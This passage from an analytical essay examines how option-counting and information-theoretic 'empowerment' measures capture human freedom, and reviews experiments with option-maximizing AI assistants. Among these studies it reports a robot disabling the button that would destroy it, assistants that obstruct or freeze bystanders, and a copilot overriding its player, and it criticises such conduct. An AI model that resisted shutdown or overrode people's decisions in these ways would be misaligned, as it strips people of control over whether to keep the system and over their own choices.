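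This danger is smaller if we always include people's actual preferences, along with others they might form on reflection. Some danger remains, because people who have never had an opportunity may not have formed a preference for it.

### Near-duplicate options

Counting also mismeasures opportunity when options are too alike. Suppose a village has a red bus to the city, and the council can add either a blue bus on the same route or a train. The train would add more to what the villagers can do, but the count is the same because the village has two options either way.

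The third axiom is wrong because how much freedom an option adds depends on the options already available, which the axiom rules out. Even if a train alone offers as much freedom as a red bus alone, we should deny that the two remain equal when we add a blue bus to each. The blue bus gives villagers with a train a second way to travel, but adds almost nothing for villagers with a red bus. This objection would hold even if all the options were equally good, so it is independent of Sen's.

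Foster's measure doesn't count perfect duplicates as extra options. If no reasonable preference distinguishes a red bus from a blue one, a village that has the red bus gains nothing from adding the blue one. But if even one reasonable preference favours blue, the blue bus counts as a whole extra option, just as a train would. The measure uses only the order in which people rank options, so it treats a trivial preference the same as a strong one.

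Arrow's method does better because it uses the size of the difference. Suppose a villager is equally likely to be in a hurry or at leisure. In a hurry, she values the train at 10 and either bus at 4. At leisure, she values the train at 5, the red bus at 8 and the blue bus at 8.1. The red bus alone is worth 6 on average. Adding the blue bus raises this to 6.05, and adding the train instead raises it to 9.

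We could also measure variety directly. Foster mentions Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert's 1993 proposal to look at the characteristics of the options or at how dissimilar they are. If we describe journeys by their price and duration, the two buses are at the same point and the train is some distance away, so the train extends the range of journeys but the blue bus does not.

But somebody has to choose the characteristics, and this brings back the question of value that Carter hoped to avoid. We ignore the colour of a bus because hardly anyone cares about it. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Carter argues that a purely empirical measure can still assign more freedom to people whose options are more varied. This is plausible where physical differences happen to match important ones, as they do with buses and trains. It is less plausible for a ballot paper, where two boxes may be an inch apart but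 the choice between them may matter more to a voter than the choice between any two routes to the polling station.

### When more choices make life worse

Under most of these rankings, adding an option never reduces freedom. An exception is the simple count of options that someone with reasonable preferences would choose, which falls from three to one when an excellent option is added to three dreadful ones. Foster notes that treating extra options as a gain presumes that the burden of the extra decisions doesn't outweigh the value of the options, and that the person won't choose a bad option by mistake.

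Keleher's example of having to manage one's own post shows how quickly trivial choices can multiply. She lists six decisions for each letter, such as which airport it should go through and what time it should arrive. With only two possibilities for each decision, there are 64 ways to send a letter. Someone who counts options would say the sender now has 64 times as many as when the post office made the arrangements.

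Sen's point about the lost option of an unbothered life suggests that the change took an option away from Keleher. Before the change, she could drop a letter in a box and forget about it. Now she can't, even if she picks the route that the post office would have used. The change replaced an option she valued with 64 she didn't want, so it is not an exception to the rule that adding options never reduces freedom.

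So it matters whether people can ignore the new decisions. If the post office let customers specify a route but handled everyone else's letters as before, Keleher would keep nearly all the peace she had. She might lose a little, because other people could blame her for a late letter that she could have sent by a faster road.

We have to be careful how much we include in an option's description. If we always included the full set from which a person chose it, as in Sen's notation *x/S*, no set would contain another. We could then describe any loss as an exchange of one group of options for another, and we would learn nothing from the rule that adding options never reduces freedom. Keleher's description is reasonable because people recognizably want to be free of postal decisions, and we can ask them whether they do.

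Their answers will differ. A woman who sends insulin to her mother in hot weather may want to decide when the van comes and how long the parcel sits at the airport. She would have good reason to object if the post office didn't let her make those decisions, even if it meant to save her the trouble.

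## How an option-maximizing assistant measures and enlarges options

An engineer who wants a machine to widen people's options has to turn some ranking of options into a number a computer can calculate. Most designs start from empowerment, a measure that the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. They took the mathematics from communication theory, but in simple cases measuring empowerment amounts to counting.

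### Mutual information and empowerment

Suppose a woman flips a light switch up or down at random. If the switch works, anyone who knows which way she flipped it also knows whether the lamp is on. If the wire is cut and a neighbour turns the lamp on and off at random, knowing what she did tells us nothing about the lamp. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, so it is positive when the switch works and zero when the wire is cut.

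The unit of uncertainty is the bit. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and *n* equally likely results have log₂ *n* bits, so eight equally likely results have three. If *A* is what the woman does, *S* is the state of the world afterwards and *H* is uncertainty, the mutual information between them is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

The last term is the uncertainty about the state that remains once we know what she did. If the switch works, knowing what she did reduces the uncertainty from one bit to zero, so the mutual information is one bit. It is zero if the wire is cut, and 0.53 bits if a loose connection makes the lamp do the opposite of what she intended one time in ten.

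Empowerment is the most mutual information that any pattern of behaviour could produce:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over all the probabilities with which she could choose her actions.

Here *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is the state at the end of it. The horizon is the number of steps in the sequence.

Taking the maximum means that a person's habits don't lower her empowerment. If the woman always leaves the lamp on, her behaviour carries no information because we already know what she will do. But she could flip the switch either way, so her empowerment is still one bit.

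### Why empowerment amounts to counting

In a world without chance, each sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero and the mutual information is *H*(*S*). If a person can reach *n* states, *H*(*S*) is at most log₂ *n*, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely. She can make them equally likely by picking one sequence of actions for each state and choosing among those sequences at random, so her empowerment is log₂ *n*.

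*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives this proof, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derived the same result in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment*. Since a larger number has a larger logarithm, empowerment ranks situations by how many states a person can reach. The only ranking that satisfies Pattanaik and Xu's axioms likewise depends on the number of options. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure also equals log₂ *k* when a person can attain any of *k* goals with certainty.

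Suppose a woman at home can be in any of three rooms a minute from now, including the one she is in. Her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An assistant then opens a door that she cannot open herself, and she can get to two more rooms in the same time. Her empowerment is now log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so the assistant has added 0.74 bits. The gain would be the same if she had no use for the new rooms.

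Bits and room counts rank outcomes in the same order when the outcomes are certain, but they can rank risky choices differently. Suppose the assistant could now force a lock, with an even chance of giving the woman ten rooms or shutting her in one. On average she would have 5.5 rooms, more than her current five. But her average empowerment would be 1.66 bits, less than her current 2.32, so an assistant that maximizes average empowerment would leave the lock alone. This caution seems sensible in a machine that can trap people by mistake.

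Empowerment also gives less weight to options that a person can't rely on. Suppose the newly opened door sticks half the time, leaving her where she was. Her empowerment is then log₂ 3.5, or 1.81 bits, so each of the two new rooms counts a quarter as much as a room she can reach reliably.

The count depends on how the designer describes the world. If the description includes a lamp that the woman can switch on or off from any room, the five rooms become ten states, and the lamp adds as much as five extra rooms. This is the problem of the red and blue buses again, and the mathematics doesn't solve it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the measure even finer by using whole trajectories in place of end states, and lets each action depend on what has happened so far. In a world without chance, empowerment is then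 the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. In the example of the robot and the four doors, opening a second door to the same place can then increase empowerment by adding a route, though it adds nothing when we count only places.

The time horizon matters just as much. If the two new rooms were two minutes away, a measure with a one-minute horizon would show no gain when the assistant opened the door.

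Longer horizons take much more computation. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that options in a world without chance can be measured by working out where every possible sequence of actions leads and counting the different results. Someone who can step in four directions or stand still has 125 possible sequences of three actions and about 244 million sequences of twelve. A standard algorithm handles worlds with chance, but *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that it also quickly becomes infeasible as the horizon grows.

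Sampling some sequences at random takes less computation, but it can miss options that take precise steps to reach. The tree-search paper gives the example of a bridge. Many states may lie on the far side, but an agent taking random steps will seldom get across.

### Effective empowerment

Another way to save computation is to drop the maximum. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) use effective empowerment, the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, given how she actually behaves. A computer can estimate it by watching her, without working out everything she could have done.

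Mutual information is symmetric, so effective empowerment also measures how much we learn about a person's actions by observing the later state. We can't learn more than we didn't already know, so effective empowerment can't exceed *H*(*A*), our uncertainty about what she will do. If she always does the same thing, *H*(*A*) is zero, and so is her effective empowerment, however many options she has.

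Here are three women who can all reach the same five rooms:

| Behaviour | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to each room equally often | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Goes to the kitchen nine times in ten, and otherwise to one of the other four at random | 2.32 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Always goes to the kitchen | 2.32 bits | 0 bits |

An assistant that maximized effective empowerment would gain nothing by opening more doors for the third woman unless her behaviour changed as a result, and it would lose nothing by locking every door except the kitchen's. Sen objected to a very similar conclusion about the shopper in standard consumer theory.

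Effective empowerment is a poor guide to usefulness when people are predictable, because it doesn't distinguish a woman who loves the kitchen from one who goes there because she has nowhere else to go. Still, an assistant that added options indiscriminately would be a nuisance. Myers and colleagues want to help people reach the states they desire rather than every possible state, and a person's behavior is some evidence of what she finds useful.

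Effective empowerment can also be lower for people who know what they want. The measure takes the current state as given, so it includes only the part of a person's behaviour that the state does not already predict. If the state records that a woman is hungry, and she always goes to the kitchen when hungry, her effective empowerment is zero. It would be higher if she wavered between the kitchen and the garden.

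Researchers who use effective empowerment sometimes describe it as if it were empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) compare two agents locked in separate rooms and say that the one with a key has more effective empowerment, even if it doesn't choose to leave. That is true of empowerment, but by their formula for effective empowerment, a key makes no difference if its owner is certain never to use it.

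Effective empowerment is also quite unlike Sen's effective freedom, despite the similar name. The unconscious patient whose doctors follow her wishes has effective freedom, but her effective empowerment is zero because she takes no actions that could carry information.

### How the assistant learns

These assistants learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Usually a programmer rewards success at some task. Here the reward is an estimate of the person's options. The method of Myers and colleagues works as follows:

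1. The assistant and a person act in the same surroundings while a computer records the states and both parties' actions. At first the assistant behaves randomly.
2. From these records, the program learns to predict later states in two ways, once using the person's latest action and once leaving it out. It practises by distinguishing states that really followed from states taken from elsewhere in the records.
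3. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions. It is high when the person's action made a large difference to what happened.
4. The assistant adjusts its behaviour to earn more of this reward, both now and later, and the cycle begins again.

Suppose a woman visits five rooms equally often, steps towards the kitchen and soon arrives there. Without using her step as evidence, the program would have given the kitchen a probability of one in five. If her step makes the kitchen certain, the reward is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If boxes pen her in, the predictions with and without her action are the same whatever she does, so the reward is log₂ 1, or zero. An assistant that happens to move a box out of her way will therefore start to get larger rewards, and will learn to move boxes.

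The loop does not use any information about what she wants. Myers and colleagues prove that it can still help her on average. Under their assumptions, the square root of effective empowerment is never more than a constant times the average reward people get from pursuing their own goals, so increasing empowerment raises a lower bound on that reward. The assumptions are strong. The horizon must be long, every state must be reachable, people must tend to take better actions more often, and the goals they might have must be spread evenly over all possible states. Real goals are not spread evenly, since almost everyone would rather be in the kitchen than in a cupboard. The theorem also concerns an average over goals, so it does not guarantee that the assistant will help a woman with one particular goal.

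The assistant can have goals besides maximizing options. Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, weighted by a coefficient, to an ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions.

### Tests with simulated people

In their four-block simulation, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different places where the blocks and the simulated person ended up. The option-maximizing assistant's large advantage in this simulation depended on the layout. When two blocks trapped the person in a corner, an assistant that inferred the person's goal from a short list omitting the true one still succeeded in 92 percent of trials, compared with 100 percent for the option-maximizing assistant.

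Du and colleagues also tried a proxy for empowerment that takes less computation, which they needed for later tests with people. It samples a few random trajectories and measures how widely their end points are scattered. In the centre of the grid, the assistant using this proxy still succeeded every time but took 6.7 steps on average, compared with 4.8 when it counted states and 1.9 for an assistant that knew the goal. In the corner, it failed in one trial out of a hundred. The experiment measured whether and how quickly people reached their goals, so the number of options mattered only as a means to reaching them.

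Du and colleagues' method requires a simulator in which the program can try out what the person might do. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant that could learn just by watching. They proposed three measures of a simulated agent's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states the agent might reach within the horizon.
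- Entropic choice is the uncertainty about which state it will reach, given how it behaves.
- Immediate choice is the uncertainty about its very next action.

Entropic choice equals effective empowerment in a world without chance. When chance plays a part, it can be badly misleading, because it includes uncertainty that has nothing to do with the agent's decisions. For example, a man being swept down a river towards a delta with a hundred channels has a very uncertain future but no control over it.

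Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained an agent to fetch an apple, then trained an assistant to maximize that agent's choice. In one layout, the apple lay behind a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. The assistant learned to stand on the switch when given a long enough horizon and enough weight on the future.

In another layout the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. An assistant with a short horizon sometimes stood in the entrance and kept the agent out, because an agent in a dead end has few places to go. Longer horizons fixed this. The researchers also tested Du and colleagues' method on both layouts with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. It opened the door only with a horizon of 3, but with that horizon it blocked the dead end, so none of the three horizons worked in both layouts. An assistant whose helpfulness depends this much on its horizon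 would be risky to use around people, because nobody could be sure in advance which horizon their home or workplace required.

Franzmeyer and colleagues got better results in their harder tests. In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. An assistant that maximized its partner's immediate choice learned to help about as well as one that shared the partner's reward. In a game of tag, three such assistants protected an agent from pursuers, who caught it less often than when its protectors were trained on the agent's reward. The researchers suggest that this is because the number of escape routes changes constantly, which gives a learner more feedback than the occasional penalty for being caught.

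The tests mainly measured how much reward the helped agent earned, but the researchers also checked whether choice and reward went together. In the foraging game, the agent's immediate choice was 55 percent of its maximum and its normalized reward was 94 percent with a cooperative partner, compared with 19 percent and 4 percent with a random one. This supports using choice as a stand-in for success in games where success mostly requires being free to move, although the dead end shows that choice and reward don't always go together.

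Myers and colleagues returned to the blocks problem and made it harder. With two blocks, their assistant learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but ended up about as good. With more blocks, their assistant did much better than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and prepare dishes. The assistant passed ingredients and plates to a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. The average scores were:

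| Kitchen | Maximizes effective empowerment | Infers the cook's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The gap between the first and third methods is very large, but the third is a poor baseline because it scored lower than random behaviour in every kitchen. The new assistant scored 21 to 40 percent higher than random behaviour.

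In one episode that Myers and colleagues describe, the assistant could have added an onion to a nearly full pot. Instead, it waited for the cook to start filling an empty pot and added an onion to that one. The measure rewards this because the cook's choice of pot then had a larger effect on what followed. The score measures only how the cooking went, although the assistant's behavior looks like deference. Neither this study nor Franzmeyer and colleagues' tested an assistant with a real person.

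### Tests with pilots and programmers

Du and colleagues compared an ordinary assistant with the same assistant given an added bonus for options. Their 20 participants played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program could alter the player's commands but was not given the flags' location. Each participant played 50 rounds with a copilot rewarded for successful landings, and 50 with one that also received a bonus for how widely the craft's possible end points were scattered.

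Participants landed successfully in 33 percent of rounds with the bonus and 17 percent without it. With the bonus, the copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which gave participants more time to steer. On a seven-point survey scale, they agreed more strongly that the copilot made parts of the task easier when it had the bonus (6.4 against 5.55). They also felt more in control of the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. Some participants' comments suggest that they gained stability but lost some control over the sideways thrusters.

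The study measured task success, opinions about the help and a feeling of control, and found clear evidence of improvement only in task success and opinions. It did not measure how many places the player could steer to. The bonus couldn't isolate the player's own options either, because the player and the copilot flew the same craft, so the scatter of its end points reflected what they could do together.

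When Du and colleagues set the bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. They attribute this to too much emphasis on stability. We might also expect a machine designed to keep options open to hover, since landing ends the flight.

The programming assistant that Ellis and colleagues built in 2025 is further from the original definition. Effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about what a person will do, so they reasoned that if a language model can predict what a programmer will type next, typing it carries little information about the future. Their assistant therefore writes only the predictable text.

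To train the assistant, the researchers started with programs that another language model, standing in for human programmers, had written for 4,138 competition problems. They cut each program at a random point and had a language model judge how likely the next stretch of text was, without seeing the problem the program was meant to solve. The assistant then learned to write the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold, so nobody had to tell it which suggestions were good.

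The reasoning is right that predictable text has low effective empowerment, but unpredictable text may have little too. A programmer's name for a variable may be hard to guess and still make no difference to what her program can do. An assistant that stops there to let her choose the name leaves her an unimportant decision.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 new problems with a language model playing the programmer. The programmer solved 17.6 percent of the problems with one version of their assistant and 7.0 percent with the best alternative built on the same model. With a stronger simulated programmer, the figures were 28.2 and 17.0 percent. The assistants were small models and the problems came from programming contests, so we can't assume the method would help as much in ordinary software work.

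Their study with 18 programmers compared the trained assistant with an untrained one that could suggest at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Participants preferred the trained assistant. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and participants accepted a larger share of them, 8.1 percent compared with 6.2 percent. More participants also rated its suggestions as more relevant, but this result was not statistically significant.

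The 26 percent reduction in deletions is weak evidence that the trained assistant's suggestions were more accurate, character for character. Participants later deleted 9.6 characters for each suggestion they had accepted from the trained assistant and 12.9 for each from the other, but the trained assistant's suggestions were only about half as long, averaging 44 characters compared with 82. If the accepted suggestions were of typical length, participants deleted about 22 percent of what they accepted from the trained assistant and only 16 percent from the other. The accepted suggestions may not have been typical, so this doesn't show that the trained assistant was worse.

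The programming study measured preference, acceptance and deletions, and its simulations measured task success. Neither measured whether programmers could reach more possible programs after accepting a suggestion. That would be hard to measure, but without it we can't tell whether people liked the assistant because it widened their options or because it interrupted them less and wrote shorter suggestions.

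Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring options directly, though with simulated people. They put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids, and rewarded the assistant at every step for the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. During training, they recorded the effective empowerment of both the user and the bystander, and how often each reached a goal. In many of the grids, the bystander, whom the assistant was not rewarded for helping, ended up with less influence than if the assistant had moved at random.

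## What an option measure misses about the process of choosing

The bystander in the experiments by Yang and colleagues lost influence to an assistant that wasn't trying to harm him. We can express that loss in bits, but we can't tell from the number who caused it or whether anyone consulted him, and both matter to the process aspect of freedom. Scoring some simple cases, beginning with Natasha's evening, shows how much a measure of options leaves out.

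### Doors that people lock and doors that storms jam

Suppose Natasha can spend the evening at home, at a café, at the cinema or with a friend. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or two bits. If her guardians lock her in, she ends up at home whatever she does, and her empowerment falls to zero.

Empowerment also handles the ordered outing quite well. If the guardians would push her out of the house when she tried to stay, they have removed one of her four places, so her score falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, even though she goes where she would have gone anyway.

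Suppose a storm jams the door. Natasha again has zero bits, as she did when the guardians locked it, because the formula contains only the probability that each of her actions leads to each later state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* averages even the robot's own behaviour into the environment. Guardians, storms and assistants therefore all enter the calculation in the same way, as things that make some states easier or harder to reach. Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure shares this feature by design, since their first axiom makes a person's ability to attain a goal depend only on how probable different courses of events are.

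Natasha's empowerment is still zero bits if we follow Sen's idea of comprehensive outcomes and describe the state more fully, so that being at home because guardians locked the door differs from being at home because of a storm. Empowerment counts only the differences her actions can make, and by the time she tries the door, she can't change who or what shut it.

The repair works better for Heitzig and Potham's measure. A designer could add "nobody confines me" to the list of goals a person might have, and Natasha would attain that goal in the storm but not under guard. But it would be one of a great many goals, so access to another room or two could make up for losing it.

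A helper should open a door whatever shut it, but the assistant can also shut doors itself. Suppose a woman has five rooms, and the assistant can open two more by a mechanism that locks her study. This would take her from five rooms to six, or from 2.32 bits to 2.58, so the assistant locks the study. She might think herself lucky if a storm had made the same exchange, but she could reasonably resent it from a machine that never asked which rooms she used.

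Threats are even harder to detect. Before the thugs threatened Kim, he could stay at home or go out, which gave him one bit. Afterwards he can stay at home, or go out and be punished. These are two distinguishable results, so he still has one bit. His score falls only if the punishment would limit what he could do later and the horizon is long enough to include that. A threat to break his legs might lower it, but a threat to humiliate him would not.

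### Asking first

Suppose two assistants open the same door for the same woman, but only one asks her first. Once the door is open, her empowerment is the same in both cases, because it is calculated from the present state forward.

An option-maximizing assistant can still have a reason to ask. If it acts on her answer, answering gives her another way to affect the outcome. Suppose she can reach three rooms with the door shut and five with it open, and the description of the state includes the door. An assistant that always opens the door gives her five possible results. One that opens it only if she says yes gives her eight, since she can end up in any of five rooms with the door open or any of three with it shut. That is three bits instead of 2.32, if the horizon covers both the question and the walk.

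But if she can easily shut the door herself, she can get all eight results without being asked, and the assistant has no reason to ask. She may still mind that it opened her door. The reward for asking also has little to do with how much the decision matters to her. If she can't reach the light switch, letting her decide about the lamp doubles the number of results she can get, which adds one bit, while letting her decide about the door adds only 0.68 bits.

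Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot maximizing empowerment would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because the measure doesn't account for people giving commands by mistake. In one of their examples, a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten and loses a little from each delay, and their own robot asks her to confirm her order once before it acts.

This is a useful precaution, but the robot asks only to catch errors. If the error rate in the formula is zero, the robot obeys at once. The person in the example has also already given an order, so we can't tell whether the robot would ask before doing something she never requested.

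They add that a robot maximizing empowerment would have no reason to make binding commitments, because it would not model what people believe about its future behaviour. Their robot would make such commitments, because a person can plan much better around a machine if she knows what it will do when she gives it an order.

Some evidence suggests that people care about who decides as well as what gets done. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI system should do and who should keep authority over important decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for the experience itself. The paper suggests that users should be able to hand over the work while choosing when the system needs their approval.

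*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI system's output does not give people control over the action that follows. For example, a man who can only accept or reject a finished letter to his landlord has a veto, but the assistant has already decided which grievances to mention and how angry to sound.

### Options that depend on permission

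In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' simulations, a door stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. If we assume the assistant will stay there, the apple behind the door counts as much as if the assistant had wedged the door open and left. The same is true of options that depend on the company operating the assistant. If the calculation treats the company's cooperation as certain, a woman whose front door opens only while the company keeps her account active has as many bits as a woman with an ordinary key.

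We could include the chance that the company changes its mind. Suppose a woman has three rooms of her own and two more that the company could close to her, with a 1% chance that it does so just as she tries to enter, leaving her where she was. Her empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to 2.29. It would fall by the same amount if the company had no such power but those two doors stuck 1% of the time.

Pettit's objection to living by someone's favour is separate from the concern that options may be unreliable. Natasha's indulgent guardians might be less likely to stop her than the weather is, but she still depends on their indulgence. The probability of losing an option measures how insecure it is, but not whether she has to please anyone to keep it.

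Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their measure needs an addition to discourage dependence on the machine. They suggest making the system assume a small probability that it will start acting at random, or even minimizing people's power. A robot that made the second assumption would have a reason to wedge the door open rather than stand on the switch. This is fairly close to Pettit, who asks what would happen to people if the powerful lost their goodwill. But the robot would still weight that possibility by its probability, so a large enough gain in options could outweigh the dependence.

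Dependence also affects whether people can get rid of the assistant. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most of the cases they consider, the robot disables the destroy button, because a person who pressed it would permanently lose the robot's help. The robot leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or its help makes too large a difference to her power.

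So the more a person relies on this robot, the less say she may have over whether it keeps running. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. But it is clearly objectionable under the process aspect of freedom, because whether to keep an assistant is her decision, and the machine has no right to make it for her even if she ends up with more options.

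### Wishes granted whatever the person does

Suppose an assistant brings a woman tea at four o'clock, whatever she does, because she likes tea then. This adds nothing to the option measure, as we can show from the formula for mutual information.

Let *p*(*s* | *a*) be the probability of state *s* after she takes action *a*, and let *p*(*s*) be its probability when we don't know what she did. The mutual information between her actions and the resulting state is the average of

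log₂ [*p*(*s* | *a*) / *p*(*s*)].

If the tea comes regardless, *p*(*s* | *a*) equals *p*(*s*) for every action. The ratio is then always one, so its logarithm is zero. The average is zero however she behaves, so the maximum over all the ways she could behave is zero too. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) states more generally that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state. Effective empowerment can't be higher than empowerment, so it is zero as well.

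The result depends on three assumptions. We described the state only by what she has to drink, ignoring everything else she can do that afternoon. We counted only what she does within the horizon, so an instruction she gave last year makes no difference. Most importantly, we assumed that the assistant doesn't respond to her. If she can get coffee by saying "coffee", her words are an action that changes the outcome, and they count as much as making the coffee herself. Empowerment therefore includes control that people exercise by giving instructions.

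Empowerment leaves out cases like the unconscious patient's, where someone else acts on what a person would choose and she does nothing. Effective freedom requires the result to depend on *G*, what she would choose, while empowerment measures whether it depends on *A*, what she does. Suppose the husband who plans every holiday has a wife who is equally likely to prefer the mountains or the sea. If he always books the one she would have chosen, the holiday carries one bit of information about her preference but none about her actions.

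Empowerment thus measures control freedom, not effective freedom. An engineer could try to measure the link between results and preferences instead, but the machine would then have to find out what people prefer, which option-maximizing assistants are meant to avoid. Heitzig and Potham's measure has the same limitation. If the possible goals are tea, coffee and no drink, a person who always gets tea attains exactly one of the three, so her power is log₂ 1, which is again zero.

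This feature is attractive when people want to do things for themselves. If the woman used to decide whether to make tea, an assistant that always brings it has taken one bit away from her, so a machine trained on this measure has a reason not to bring it. The feature is less attractive when people don't want to do things for themselves, since by the same reasoning an assistant could gain six bits by making Keleher choose among her 64 postal routes.

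### People whom the assistant is not helping

Bystanders, too, can have access without influence. If porters carry a man from room to room on their own timetable, he gets everywhere but has no influence over where he goes. Yang and colleagues use effective empowerment partly for this reason. Some earlier measures of a machine's side effects are based on which states remain reachable, and these could show no loss when other people provide all of someone's access.

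The trained assistant is defined as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over a whole episode is lower with the trained assistant than with a reference assistant. Both totals give later moments slightly less weight. The user and the bystander follow fixed rules in both cases, so any difference comes from the assistant.

They also prove a theorem about when this happens. Consider actions that give the user more influence and reduce the bystander's by at least a certain amount. The bystander's loss from these actions is at least that amount multiplied by how much more often the trained assistant takes them than the reference assistant does. If this minimum loss is greater than everything he gains from other differences between the two assistants, he ends up with less influence. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't establish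 how often real assistants meet its condition. But it shows that an assistant can disempower someone without any aim that concerns him.

To see how often it happens, Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. Boxes near the user's starting point gave the assistant something to do. The user and the bystander were simple programs that took the shortest path to a goal. When they reached it, they scored a point and received a new goal elsewhere. The reference assistant acted at random.

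The researchers tested four kinds of assistant on 100 layouts each. The first could push boxes next to it, and the second could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box on the grid. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. They trained each kind either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The assistants disempowered the bystander in between 27 and 96 percent of layouts:

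| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's effective empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for assistants that could only move nearby boxes, with no statistically significant differences, but their results differed sharply for more capable assistants. Greater capability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. When the option-maximizing assistant gained the ability to move any box, it disempowered him less often, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone else.

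The last row may be weaker evidence than it seems that maximizing options is gentler on bystanders than inferring goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated his movements as interference. The option-maximizing assistant's reward came from simulations in which the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for his movements and gained little by stopping them. If this is right, the bystander kept his freedom because of how the programmers estimated the user's influence, and a different estimate might have made freezing him worthwhile.

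The estimate is also cruder than the definition. It measures how much the first of three moves affects where a person ends up, when that move is random and everyone, including the assistant, moves at random afterwards. It therefore records a person's loss of influence over their own position in the next few steps, but could miss slower or less physical losses.

The assistants disempowered the bystander in ways that raise the question about locked and jammed doors again. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box, but the user never had a goal there, so it left him where he was.

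Both count as disempowerment, but the first assistant obstructs the bystander and the second only fails to rescue him. The second case counts because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes free him by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the second assistant would have caused no loss. Many people would still blame a helper who walked past a trapped man, but for neglect rather than interference. The percentages combine both kinds of case and count any loss, however small, so they don't show how much influence bystanders typically lost.

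One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's influence as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues added the two with equal weight and tested the new assistant on 110 further layouts. The ordinary option-maximizing assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant increased the bystander's influence in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the researchers point out that nobody knows the correct weights.

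Any choice of weights would also leave out part of the bystander's possible complaint. As Yang and colleagues say, bystanders never consented to the system. An assistant that protected the bystander's options better would be easier to live with, but he would still have had no say in how it rearranged the space he shares.

### Assistants already in use

Millions of people now make decisions with the help of language models, and researchers have begun to study how this affects the way they choose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report in *Who's in Charge?* that developers typically train these models to produce answers that people rate highly, and also use examples based on written principles. The models were not trained to maximize anyone's options. Ellis and colleagues believed in 2025 that they were the first to train language-model agents to maximize empowerment. The studies therefore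 can't show what option-maximizing assistants do, but they can show how people might lose control over a decision while keeping all their options.

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, used an automated system to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

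In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner. The model wrote complete messages for them, sometimes with instructions about when to send them, and the users appeared to send them almost unchanged. The researchers report that some users later regretted this, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

These users could still have written whatever they liked, and the model had offered them one more message to consider, so their empowerment would be no lower than before. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point when they say their concept concerns what actually happens to people, not what people are capable of. Effective empowerment might fall, because a user who sends every draft unchanged is predictable once we have seen the draft. But it would be just as low for a user who predictably rejected the draft and sent what she had always meant to say.

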